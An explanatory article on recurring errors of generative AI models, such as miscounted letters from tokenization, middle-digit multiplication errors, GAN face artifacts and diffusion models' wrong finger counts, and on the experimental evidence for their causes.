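# Characteristic errors of AI models: hands, letter counts, arithmetic and their causes

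## What is a failure signature, and how can its cause be found?

Generative AI models make some errors that people almost never make. Image generators of the early 2020s drew hands with six fingers. Language models, asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", commonly answered two. Bai, Pres and colleagues (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025) trained a small network to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers and found that it learned the outer digits of the product but never the middle ones. For 4,837 × 6,291 = 30,429,567, such a network would get the leading 3 and the final 567 right but make a mistake somewhere in the 0429 between them.

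The simplest versions of these errors tend to disappear. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered the plain strawberry question correctly but still gave wrong counts for slight variants of it.

A *failure signature* is an error that recurs in a recognisable form across many outputs of a model or a group of models. For example, thousands of multiplication errors that all occur in the middle digits are a signature, and the pattern is a clue to what the network computes and what it leaves out. A signature is one kind of fingerprint, the term researchers use for any regularity, mistaken or not, that identifies which model made an output. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 current language models to list 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 by first instinct. A small classifier identified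 the right model from a single list 92.7% of the time.

Fingerprints show at what level a regularity can occur. Some belong to a whole design. Generators from rival companies drew the six-fingered hand, and they mainly had their method in common. Others belong to a lineage, meaning one developer's models or the models that share a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces). When Meng and colleagues gave their classifier four lists instead of one, it still confused only models from the same developer. Others belong to a single model. *Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks* (2024) describes thirty sets of three image-sharpening networks, identical within each set except for the random numbers that started their training, and a classifier told the three apart with 98.6% accuracy. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) had explained why this happens in an older kind of image generator.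 Training from different starting points leads to different final weights, even when the results look equally good.

The word "family" needs a qualifier because it covers both of the wider levels. Diffusion models are a family by design, while Llama models are a family by lineage. The level of an error also narrows down its possible causes. For example, one company's private data cannot explain a mistake that its competitors' models share.

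### How a language model works

A language model receives text as numbers, each standing for a *token*, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from a data compression method. The procedure starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

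Suppose the whole text consists of "berry" six times, "merry" twice and "straw" four times. If we leave out the end-of-word mark that the original method adds, and break ties in favour of the leftmost pair, the merges are as follows.

| Merge | Pair | Count | "berry" | "merry" | "straw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 8 | b·er·r·y | m·er·r·y | s·t·r·a·w |
| 2 | er + r | 8 | b·err·y | m·err·y | s·t·r·a·w |
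| 3 | err + y | 8 | b·erry | m·erry | s·t·r·a·w |
| 4 | b + erry | 6 | berry | m·erry | s·t·r·a·w |
| 5–8 | s + t, st + r, str + a, stra + w | 4 each | berry | m·erry | straw |

Nine letters and eight merges make a vocabulary of 17 tokens. To split a new word into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, as *BPE-Dropout* (2019) describes. "Strawberry", which never appeared in the text, becomes "straw" and "berry". If the tokens are numbered in order of creation, the model receives 17 and 13, which don't show that the word has three r's.

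Tokenizer vocabularies hold roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), and they differ between developers. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's each split it into five.

The tokens then pass through a *transformer*, the network design behind most language models. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up under the token's number and combines with a code for its position. In every layer the network computes three more vectors for each token: a query (what information the token needs), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information itself). To update token A, the network multiplies A's query with the key of every token B up to and including A, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds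 up the values in those proportions:

w(A,B) = exp(q_A · k_B / √d) / Σ_C exp(q_A · k_C / √d)

update to A = Σ_B w(A,B) · v_B

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. This operation, called *attention*, is the only way information moves between positions in a standard transformer. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. Each model has a fixed number of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred, so a hard question gets no more computation per token than an easy one, though the model can get more passes by first writing out intermediate text (*reasoning tokens*).

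Developers train the network on *next-token prediction*. At each position in trillions of tokens of text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the penalty is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. The training program gradually adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. The finished model writes by picking a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it to the text and predicting again. Later training on good answers and on ratings changes the model's manner and some of its skills, but most of its abilities come from this first stage. The penalty rewards likely text, so it rewards correct text only to the extent that correct text is also likely.

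### How a diffusion model makes an image

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε to produce x = a·x₀ + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1. The result ranges from slightly grainy when b is small to nearly pure static when b is close to 1. The network receives x and the noise level and estimates ε. It is trained to minimize the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise.

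To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure static. It uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a little of that estimate, and repeats this over many steps until a clean picture remains. A text prompt, turned into vectors, steers the estimates at each step. Dividing the ideal noise estimate by b and reversing its sign gives the *score function*, which is the direction in which the image becomes more probable at that noise level.

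When a blurred patch could be either a finger or the gap between two fingers, the estimate with the lowest expected squared penalty is an average of the two possibilities. Later steps usually turn the patch into one or the other, but no step counts fingers. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) hypothesizes that a related kind of smoothing causes extra fingers.

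### Four candidate causes

*Architecture* is the structure of the network, which determines which information each computation can receive. A fixed number of layers is an architectural limit. *Training data* can cause errors by containing too much or too little of something. A common result is a *default answer*, which follows what is frequent in the data instead of what is in the question or image. The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimises, such as the penalty for a poor next-token prediction. *Input encoding* is how text or images are converted into the units the model receives.

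Several papers blame the training objective. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that many odd failures arise when the likely next word differs from the right answer. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) reports the same failures in a transformer and in Mamba, a design that reads text through a running memory, and concludes that the objective is at fault rather than the transformer. *CausalNTP* (2026) derives the best possible next-token predictor for artificial data with a known causal structure, and finds that the standard objective causes certain failures, such as a wrong answer to a maths problem after someone adds an irrelevant sentence. This is a strong argument against architecture as the cause, since an ideal predictor has no architectural limits. It is weaker at separating the objective from the data, because a predictor that matches its data perfectly also inherits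 any misleading correlations in them.

Encoding is a separate cause from architecture, data and objective, but discussions of this kind often omit it. It is easily confused with the first two because a tokenizer learns its merges from data and sits at the entrance to the network. However, a developer fixes the tokenizer before training starts and can borrow it from elsewhere, as Meta did when it reused the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 for its OPT models. A tokenizer can also impose limits that more data cannot remove. The tokenizer of Google's T5 cannot represent curly braces, so no amount of program code in the training data could have given the network a brace as input. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) describe both cases in *TokSuite*. To test the tokenizer's effect separately, they trained 14 language models with the same architecture, data sources and starting weights, and changed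 only the tokenizer.

They then asked the models easy questions, first in clean form and then with changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual symbols. On average, the most robust model lost 17% of its accuracy on the altered questions, and the least robust lost 27%. Model size made little difference. With the same tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) lost 26%, 26% and 22%. One unavoidable flaw in the design is that the models were trained on different amounts of text, because a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens covers about 100 gigabytes under one tokenizer and 471 under another. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text, and the differences in robustness remained.

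Byte-pair encoding loses no information, unlike T5's vocabulary, which lacks braces. Anyone with the byte-pair vocabulary can turn the tokens back into letters. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfectly trained model would give a string of characters the same probability under any such tokenizer. Real models do not. In a small one, a word fragment can be up to 17 times as probable when it has its own token, and at 850 million parameters the factor is about 2.7. This kind of encoding therefore makes some facts, including spellings, hard but not impossible to learn.

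### What counts as evidence for a cause

An explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is true, but machine learning researchers have a record of treating plausible explanations as findings. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, give the example of batch normalisation, a technique that speeds up training. Its inventors credited its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" but never said exactly how to measure that shift. Other researchers repeated the explanation and called it well known, but later experiments suggested it might be wrong.

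Correlations across models are slightly better evidence of a cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, gave 19 open models the same token twice in a row and recorded which token each predicted next. Two models from one lineage agreed more often than two that shared only a tokenizer. But models from one lineage also tend to share data, architecture and training settings, and Vera Zúñiga states that the comparison cannot explain why any two models differ.

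An arbitrary cutoff can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Comparing words that have their own token with words that lack one would mislead, because the words with tokens are also more common. Lesci and colleagues instead compared fragments near a cutoff. Byte-pair encoding adds fragments to the vocabulary in order and stops at an arbitrary number, so fragments just before and just after the stopping point are much alike, except that only the earlier ones have a token. If the probability a model assigns to the fragments jumps at that point, having a token is probably the cause.

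The strongest evidence of a cause comes from an *intervention*, an experiment that changes one suspected cause and holds the others fixed. The idea has a long history in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat a cause as a means of manipulating its effect. An intervention can remove the error from a model that had it, or produce the error in a small model trained from scratch.

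Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A remedy may compensate for a cause without removing it, just as glasses correct blurred vision that was not caused by a lack of glasses. Reproducing an error in a small model shows that a cause can produce it, but not whether the same cause is at work in a commercial system thousands of times larger. Findings from small models can still hold at larger scales. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and found that they largely confirmed differences between architectures that artificial tasks had predicted in models of under 100 million. Ordinary test scores can be a less reliable guide. Part 4.1 of the same series (2025) reports that a new random start or a reshuffling of the data can change accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to hide many reported effects.

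Interventions are also easy to misread when an error has more than one cause. Some errors appear only when several conditions are all present. Removing any one of them cures the error, so experimenters who remove different conditions may each conclude that they have found the sole cause. Multiplication errors seem to fit this pattern. Bai and colleagues kept the transformer and the digit-by-digit encoding and changed only the training, by showing the network worked steps and gradually withdrawing them. Accuracy on four-digit products rose from under 1% to 100%.

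Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changed the encoding and the architecture together. Wei laid out two binary numbers as a grid of partial products and trained a 321-parameter network that repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error. Five other networks, including transformers, received the same grid and failed completely on numbers longer than those in training, so the new encoding was not enough without a suitable architecture. Finding out whether the architecture would have been enough without the encoding requires running the cell-by-cell network on ordinary strings of digits.

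In other cases, several causes are each sufficient to produce an error, so removing one does not remove the error. A model might miscount the r's in a misspelled "strawberry" because tokens hide the letters, or because it has learned "three" as the default answer to a famous question. With a tokenizer that exposed every letter, the model could still answer "three" by default. If an error persists after a suspected cause is removed, we can therefore conclude only that the cause was not necessary in that model, and it may still be sufficient.

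## Why did early face generators get ears, earrings and teeth wrong?

Between about 2016 and 2021, the most realistic artificial faces came from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs). The faces had recurring flaws: faint checkerboards, blobs like water droplets, teeth that stayed put while the head turned, and earrings that did not match. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most purposes, but the old flaws are still instructive because researchers eliminated some of them by changing one part of the network. There is a popular explanation for mismatched earrings and eyes, but no comparable experiment supports it.

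### How a GAN learns

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives either a photograph x or a generated image and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator and adjusting the generator. The discriminator is adjusted to lower −ln D(x) − ln(1 − D(G(z))), which raises its estimates for photographs and lowers them for fakes. The generator is adjusted to lower −ln D(G(z)). The training program calculates how each pixel would have to change to raise D, then works backward from those changes to adjust the generator's weights. In theory, training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell generated images from photographs better than chance.

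The generator never receives photographs and learns about faces only through the discriminator. A flaw can therefore persist because the discriminator doesn't penalise it, or because the generator's structure makes it hard to avoid.

The face generators in this section start from a grid of typically 4 × 4 cells and enlarge it in stages to as many as 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At each stage, *convolutions* add detail by computing each cell's new value from a small block of cells around it, usually 3 × 3.

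### Checkerboards

Many early generators enlarged the grid by "deconvolution", in which each cell of the small grid adds values to a square of cells on the larger one, and these squares can overlap. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) pointed out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the overlap is often uneven. If the squares are three cells wide and start two cells apart, the cells along a line receive 2, 1, 2, 1 contributions. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so rows of 4, 2, 4, 2 alternate with rows of 2, 1, 2, 1, which makes a checkerboard.

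The remedy was to copy each cell into a larger block and then apply an ordinary convolution. The images had checkerboards at two scales when the last two layers used deconvolution, at one scale when only the last layer did, and none when no layer did. The pattern also appeared in the output of untrained generators with random weights, so it came from the architecture rather than the data or the training objective.

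Checkerboards could also have causes other than deconvolution. A network can in principle learn weights that cancel the uneven overlap, and it can also learn weights that produce a checkerboard where the overlap is even. Odena and colleagues found milder checkerboards in models with even overlap. They also produced strong ones by having the discriminator's first layer move across the image two pixels at a time, which gives some pixels much larger corrections than their neighbours. They showed sample images but did not report how often the flaw occurred.

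### Droplets

StyleGAN, a face generator that Nvidia introduced in 2018, put a blob that looked like a water droplet into most of its images. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found that even when the blob wasn't visible, it was present inside the network from the 64 × 64 stage onward. The blob was puzzling because a discriminator should easily learn to detect it.

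They traced the droplet to a normalisation step. At each stage the network holds many grids of numbers, called feature maps, and StyleGAN rescaled each map separately to a standard mean and spread. This erases how strong one map is relative to another, which later layers may need. The network can get around this by creating a spike in a map. If one cell in a 64 × 64 map has a value 200 times the map's usual spread, it more than triples the spread of the whole map, so normalisation shrinks the other cells' values to about 30% of what they would otherwise be. Varying the spike's height therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, but the spike leaves a blob in the image.

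Karras and colleagues replaced the step with one that divides the convolution's weights by their expected effect on the spread:

w″ = w′ / √(Σ w′²)

Here w′ are the weights after the network has adjusted them for the image's style, and the sum runs over all the weights that feed one output map. The divisor no longer depends on the values in the map, so a spike can't change it. The droplets disappeared completely. In perhaps 0.1% of the original StyleGAN's images, the droplet failed to form and the image was badly corrupted, as one would expect if the network relied on the droplet.

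The standard quality score, *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), hardly changed, going from 4.40 to 4.39, even though a flaw in most of the images had vanished. FID compares the features that an image classifier extracts from generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The tiny change shows that FID is poor evidence about any particular artifact.

Normalisation alone probably did not cause the blobs. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) reports that they are absent from an earlier GAN with the same stage-by-stage structure and from style-transfer networks with the same normalisation. The combination of that structure and normalisation produces the blobs, and removing the normalisation stops them.

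### Teeth and textures that stay in place

Gradually changing StyleGAN's input numbers can turn a face smoothly from left to right, but the teeth often stayed aligned with the camera and then jumped to a new position. Karras and colleagues blamed *progressive growing*, a training method that starts with a small network producing 8 × 8 images and later adds layers for higher resolutions. Each layer is temporarily the last one and has to produce the sharpest detail it can. They believed that this left too much fine detail in the middle of the network and tied features to certain positions.

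StyleGAN2, the next version, dropped progressive growing and redesigned both networks, and FID improved from 4.34 to 3.31. Dropping progressive growing alone gave an FID of 4.32, so nearly all of the gain came from the redesign. The evidence about teeth consists of videos and example pictures.

In StyleGAN2, hair, fur and skin texture also had this problem, sticking to fixed pixels while the face moved beneath them. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, attributed this to *aliasing*. A grid with s samples across the picture can represent patterns of up to s/2 cycles, and anything finer reappears as a false, coarser pattern that depends on where the grid points fall. Imperfect enlargement leaves a faint trace of the old grid, and nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, put sharp corners into smooth signals. The network can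 use both effects to infer absolute pixel positions, and training can amplify them even when they are faint.

To measure the problem, they shifted the generator's input and compared the resulting image with a shifted copy of the original. They expressed the match in decibels, where every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. They then rebuilt the generator step by step, here for 256 × 256 faces:

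| Change (each row keeps those above) | Match after a shift (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can shift | 16.23 | 4.79 |
| No random noise added to pixels | 15.81 | 4.54 |
| Simplified generator | 19.47 | 5.21 |
| Margin around the image, better enlargement | 24.62 | 6.02 |
| Filtering around nonlinear steps | 30.60 | 6.35 |
| Stronger filtering in all but the finest layers | 43.90 | 4.78 |
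| Input that the network can move and rotate | 45.20 | 4.64 |
| Filters tuned for each layer | 63.01 | 4.62 |

Removing the noise did not improve the match in the second row, but when Karras and colleagues put the noise back into the finished network, the match fell from 63.01 to 24.46 dB. The old generator had several sources of positional information, each enough to make textures stick, so testing the noise alone would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

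At 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the match rose from 13.58 to 61.21 dB, a nearly 60,000-fold reduction in squared error, while FID barely changed, from 2.70 to 2.79. The videos show textures moving with the face. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same diagnosis to the Stable Diffusion family of diffusion models.

The new generator, StyleGAN3, did not use progressive growing and had little aliasing, but its teeth still did not follow the head properly. Progressive growing may well have made the teeth worse, but it cannot have been the only cause. Karras and colleagues suspected the discriminator, which they had not changed and which may have come to favour front teeth at certain pixels, but they did not test this in the same work. The redesign may also have introduced banding on the skin, which *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes in nearly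 every showcase image from StyleGAN3 but in no StyleGAN2 samples.

### Earrings, eyes and pupils

The usual explanation for mismatched earrings is that nothing in the generator makes distant parts of a face agree. The geometry makes this plausible, since two ears 500 pixels apart in a 1,024-pixel image are about 4 cells apart on the 8 × 8 grid but 31 cells apart on the 64 × 64 grid. StyleGAN2 has two layers at each resolution, and each layer's 3 × 3 convolution carries information only one cell. The coarse stages can therefore coordinate the position of the ears, but the pattern of an earring forms at finer stages, where the two sides are too far apart to affect each other.

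Forensic researchers measured several mismatches to detect fake faces. They commonly report the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random photograph. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Exploiting Visual Artifacts to Expose Deepfakes and Face Manipulations*, Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019) compared the colours of the two irises. On faces from ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, the colour difference alone gave an AUC of 0.814, and a classifier with more colour features reached 0.852. On faces from Glow, the figures were 0.752 and 0.843. Glow is not a GAN and has no discriminator, so mismatched eyes can arise without adversarial training.

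The layout of the face was an even better clue. In *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) gave a classifier only the positions of 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and it reached 0.94 on ProGAN faces. They compare the generator to a player of *fukuwarai*, a Japanese New Year game in which a blindfolded person places paper features on a blank face.

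StyleGAN2 largely fixed the mismatched eye colours and lopsided faces, according to Hu, Li and Lyu (*Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, 2020). They found that the reflections in a generated face's two eyes still differed in number, shape or position, whereas they nearly match in a portrait photograph. Guo, Hu and colleagues (*Eyes Tell All*, 2021) fitted ellipses to the pupils in 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces and 1,600 photographs. The generated pupils had more ragged outlines, and this difference alone separated the generated faces from the photographs with an AUC of 0.91.

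These studies give good evidence of the errors, but none altered a generator to test the cause. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to a "lack of global constraints", and Hu and colleagues to a lack of understanding of facial anatomy. A survey, *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), repeats the anatomy explanation and calls it a fundamental reason. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised repeating untested explanations in this way.

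The account also fits some of the evidence badly. A pupil is only a few dozen pixels wide, so distance cannot explain its ragged edge. StyleGAN2 added no mechanism for comparing the two sides of a face, yet the eye colours began to match. The eyes may match without a direct link, since StyleGAN's generators apply the same style settings at every position, and those could fix one colour for both eyes. Some errors may also come from ending training too early. *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?* (2021) mentions the missing link between the eyes but also notes that GANs are expensive to train, and that ones stopped early still produce asymmetric eyes.

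The closest test of the distance explanation did not use faces. In *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*, Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) noticed that GANs drew dogs with convincing fur but without clearly separate feet. They gave both networks attention across the whole image. On 128 × 128 pictures of a thousand kinds of object, attention on the 32 × 32 grid lowered FID from 22.96 to 18.28. Adding convolutional blocks of equal size there instead raised it to 27.33, so added capacity does not explain the gain. Attention made no difference on the 8 × 8 grid (22.98), where distances are already short. The distance explanation predicts this pattern, but FID is a poor measure of how well feet are drawn and does not measure errors in earrings at all.

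### Faces from newer generators

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, inspected 100 faces from each of five generators: three GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD, from 2023), the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024), and OpenAI's image generator as offered through GPT-5 in 2025. The shares for earrings and glasses are calculated only from the faces that have them.

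| Flaw | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 | GRAM-HD | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings differ | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | 20–50% | none |
| Sides of glasses differ | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none | none |
| Ear merges with hair | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% | none |
| Wrong number or shape of teeth | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Abnormal pupils | none | none | 1–20% | 1–20% | none |
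| Overly perfect look | none | none | none | over 50% | over 50% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a transformer, so attention can link the two ears, yet it still mismatched earrings in at least a fifth of cases. Linking the ears is evidently not enough to make earrings match, and diffusion models also tend to work locally. OpenAI has not published its generator's design, so it is unclear which change fixed the problem there.

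The samples are small, so a problem that appears in none of 100 images could still have a true rate of up to about 3%. The upper limit is higher for earrings because only some of the faces wear them. The row for pupils also conflicts with the 2021 study of StyleGAN2. The most likely reason is that people looking over a whole face miss irregularities of a few pixels that software detects.

Faces from newer generators had better anatomy but were easier to recognise as fake. Before any training, the study's participants judged single images correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, compared with 75–82% for GPT-5 and 88–89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer images' polished look, which is visible at a glance.

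*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) finds a related tendency toward attractive faces in 27 image generators, including those of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI. Three automated measures of attractiveness scored the generated faces 0.43 to 1.23 standard deviations above those in ordinary photographs, and human raters also found the generated faces more attractive. Neither study measured the symmetry of the faces, so the evidence on symmetry in newer generators is limited to what the people in the images wear.

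## Why do image generators draw hands with the wrong number of fingers?

The diffusion models that replaced GANs drew better faces, but they often drew hands with four or six fingers. The four main suspected causes are training photographs that show hands poorly, a network that blurs sharp distinctions, a denoising process that works on small patches, and the compressed form in which many of these models handle images.

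### Hands in photographs

The most popular explanation is that the errors come from the training data. Hands fill only a small part of most photographs. They often hold a cup or disappear into a pocket, so fewer than five fingers are visible, and captions rarely mention how many fingers there are or why some are hidden. A model trained on such pictures could learn that the number of fingers varies.

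This explains missing fingers better than extra ones, because photographs of hands with four visible fingers are common and photographs of six-fingered hands are very rare. Photographs of clasped hands show six or more fingers side by side, and a model might learn from them to put too many fingers on one hand, but that is a guess.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model on photographs that have none of these problems. They had already worked out a different explanation using data much simpler than images.

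### Outputs that fall between the training examples

In their simplest experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 examples, each a single number. The numbers came from three narrow bell curves (Gaussians) centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it practically never occurs in such data. They then used the model to generate 100 million new numbers. Most were close to 1, 2 or 3, but some fell in the gaps.

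The reason lies in the score function, the direction of increasing probability. When almost no noise is left, the correct score for a number x between 1 and 2 is

s(x) = (w₁·1 + w₂·2 − x) / σ²

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities that x came from the first or the second curve. They sum to one, and their ratio is

w₂ / w₁ = exp((x − 1.5) / σ²)

Between x = 1.49 and x = 1.51, w₂ rises from about 2% to about 98%, and the correct score changes from −189, a strong push down toward 1, to +189, an equally strong push up toward 2. The trained network learned a curve that reverses more gradually. Near the middle its push is too weak in both directions, so a number that drifts there in the last steps can get stuck. Aithal and colleagues call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a cluster in the training data.

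They then replaced the learned score with the exact one and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The procedure generated no numbers in the gaps. This shows that, for this toy problem, the error comes from the network's approximation of the score.

When the third curve was moved from 3 to 4, the model generated far fewer numbers in the wider gap. More training examples and more denoising steps also reduced interpolation. With 25 clusters on a square grid, the stray points fell only between nearest neighbours, not along the diagonals.

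The next experiment replaced points on a line with pictures, which are closer to the problem of drawing hands. Each training picture was 64 × 64 pixels and had three columns, the first for a triangle, the second for a square and the third for a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once. Around 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice, for example one square above another.

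The theory has to be extended somewhat to cover this case. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a high square and one with a low square gives two faint squares, but the model drew two solid ones. Aithal and colleagues conclude that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. In their two-dimensional map of the activity in the network's narrowest layer, the pictures with two squares lay between those with a high square and those with a low one. The map is suggestive, but the method used to make it, t-SNE, is known to distort distances, and the map is much weaker evidence than swapping in the exact score.

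### Clean photographs of hands

For the test on real hands, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a collection in which 190 people open and close their fingers against a white background. The hands are large and unobstructed, and the model used no captions. It still drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The researchers sorted about 130 of the generated images by eye and found the wrong number of fingers in 40.

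So a model can get fingers wrong even when its training data has no small hands, hidden hands or uninformative captions, though those problems may still add to the errors of commercial generators. Mode interpolation is a plausible explanation for the result. If a finger is slightly further left in some photographs and slightly further right in others, a blend of two such photographs could show a finger in both places, just as the blend of two pictures contained both squares.

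The training data could still be part of the cause, because the experiment used clean photographs but few of them. Commercial generators learn from hundreds of millions of images or more, while 5,000 photographs of 190 people leave large gaps between one training hand and the next. In the experiment with numbers, more training examples reduced interpolation, and the same might be true of hands. Testing this would require training the same network on larger and larger sets of clean hand photographs and counting the fingers it draws each time.

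In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of denoising steps affects counting errors. They trained a model on 5,050 photographs that each show exactly five fingers, then used one program to discard generated hands too deformed to count and another to count fingertips on the rest. Going from 25 to 100 steps lowered the error rate for simple shapes from 3.5% to 2.3%, as mode interpolation predicts, but raised the rate for hands from 13.0% to 14.6%. They conclude that extra steps can make finger counts worse.

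Most of that rise occurred because the extra steps made more hands clear enough to count. At 25 steps, 18.1% of hands were too deformed to count, compared with 10.6% at 100 steps. Among the countable hands, the share with the wrong number of fingers barely changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%. A slower method that takes 1,000 steps and adds fresh noise at each one did better, with 11.0% of countable hands wrong, but the added noise, rather than the extra steps, may explain the improvement. Overall, taking finer steps does little to improve hands, which suggests that the problem is in what the network has learned.

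*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan et al., 2026) gives a somewhat different account of the error. The images a model can draw can be pictured as a surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations. An image's *local intrinsic dimension* is the number of independent directions in which it can change and stay on that surface. A hand can vary in skin tone, lighting and pose. If the model also treats the number of fingers as variable, the surface has a direction that it should not have.

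Sobieski and colleagues estimated this dimension by adding a little noise to a finished image and measuring the squared error of the network's noise estimate. The network can detect noise that pushes the image off the surface, but noise along the surface looks like legitimate variation, so each direction along the surface adds about one unit to the error. Malformed hands had a higher dimension than correct ones. The researchers then altered the last part of the denoising process so that each step also moved the image toward a lower dimension. The share of hands that people judged malformed fell from 29.3% to 9.0%.

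That is a large effect, but it may not come from removing surplus dimensions. The same correction lowered the error rate on a flat grid of 25 clusters from 20.2% to 8.9%, and each cluster already spreads in both dimensions, so there was no surplus dimension to remove. Sobieski and colleagues also prove that their correction pushes images toward peaks of probability, which should help if the bad images lie in the gaps between those peaks. Their result supports the smoothness account at least as well as it supports their own.

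### Patches with no view of the whole

Smoothness describes how the learned score differs from the ideal one, but it does little to explain why the difference would appear as an extra finger. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*.

They start from an odd fact about the training objective. For a finite set of training images y, the score that minimises the penalty is

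s(x) = Σ_y W(y) · (a·y − x) / b²

W(y) ∝ exp(−‖x − a·y‖² / 2b²)

Here x is the noisy image, a and b are the shares of picture and noise in it, and the weights W(y) sum to one. The formula compares the whole noisy image with every training image, gives the most weight to the closest ones and moves the noisy image toward them. As the noise disappears, one training image gets all the weight, and the process ends in an exact copy of it. A model that met its objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set, so any new picture, good or bad, results from the model meeting that objective imperfectly.

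Kamb and Ganguli ask what happens if the network falls short because, like a purely convolutional one, it computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood. Let N(p) be the patch of pixels around pixel p. The best score available to a network that can use only this patch is

s_p(x) = Σ_y W_p(y) · (a·y_p − x_p) / b²

W_p(y) ∝ exp(−‖x_N(p) − a·y_N(p)‖² / 2b²)

The only change is that each pixel now has its own weights, based on how well the patch around it matches the patch at the same position in each training image. Pixels that are far apart can therefore follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches that agree with their neighbours. A second version of the formula also lets a patch match patches from other positions in the training images.

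A small example from their paper shows why a mosaic can contain the wrong number of things. Suppose the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and each patch is 3 × 3 pixels. The process can end in any picture where every pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule. There can be five white stripes or six, because no patch is large enough to contain them all.

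The formulas involve no training, so Kamb and Ganguli could compare them directly with trained networks. They first measured the size of the patch the networks used at each stage, which was large at the beginning and less than about five pixels wide in the last third of the process. Then they gave the formulas and the networks the same starting noise and had them produce tiny images, such as faces of 32 × 32 pixels. For one common type of convolutional network, the median r² (where 1 is a perfect match) between predicted and actual images was 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the dataset.

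The networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same mistakes from the same noise. This is strong evidence that locality is enough to cause wrong limb counts, because the formula has full access to the training images and locality is its only limitation. Kamb and Ganguli did not test hands, but their argument does not depend on the images being of clothing.

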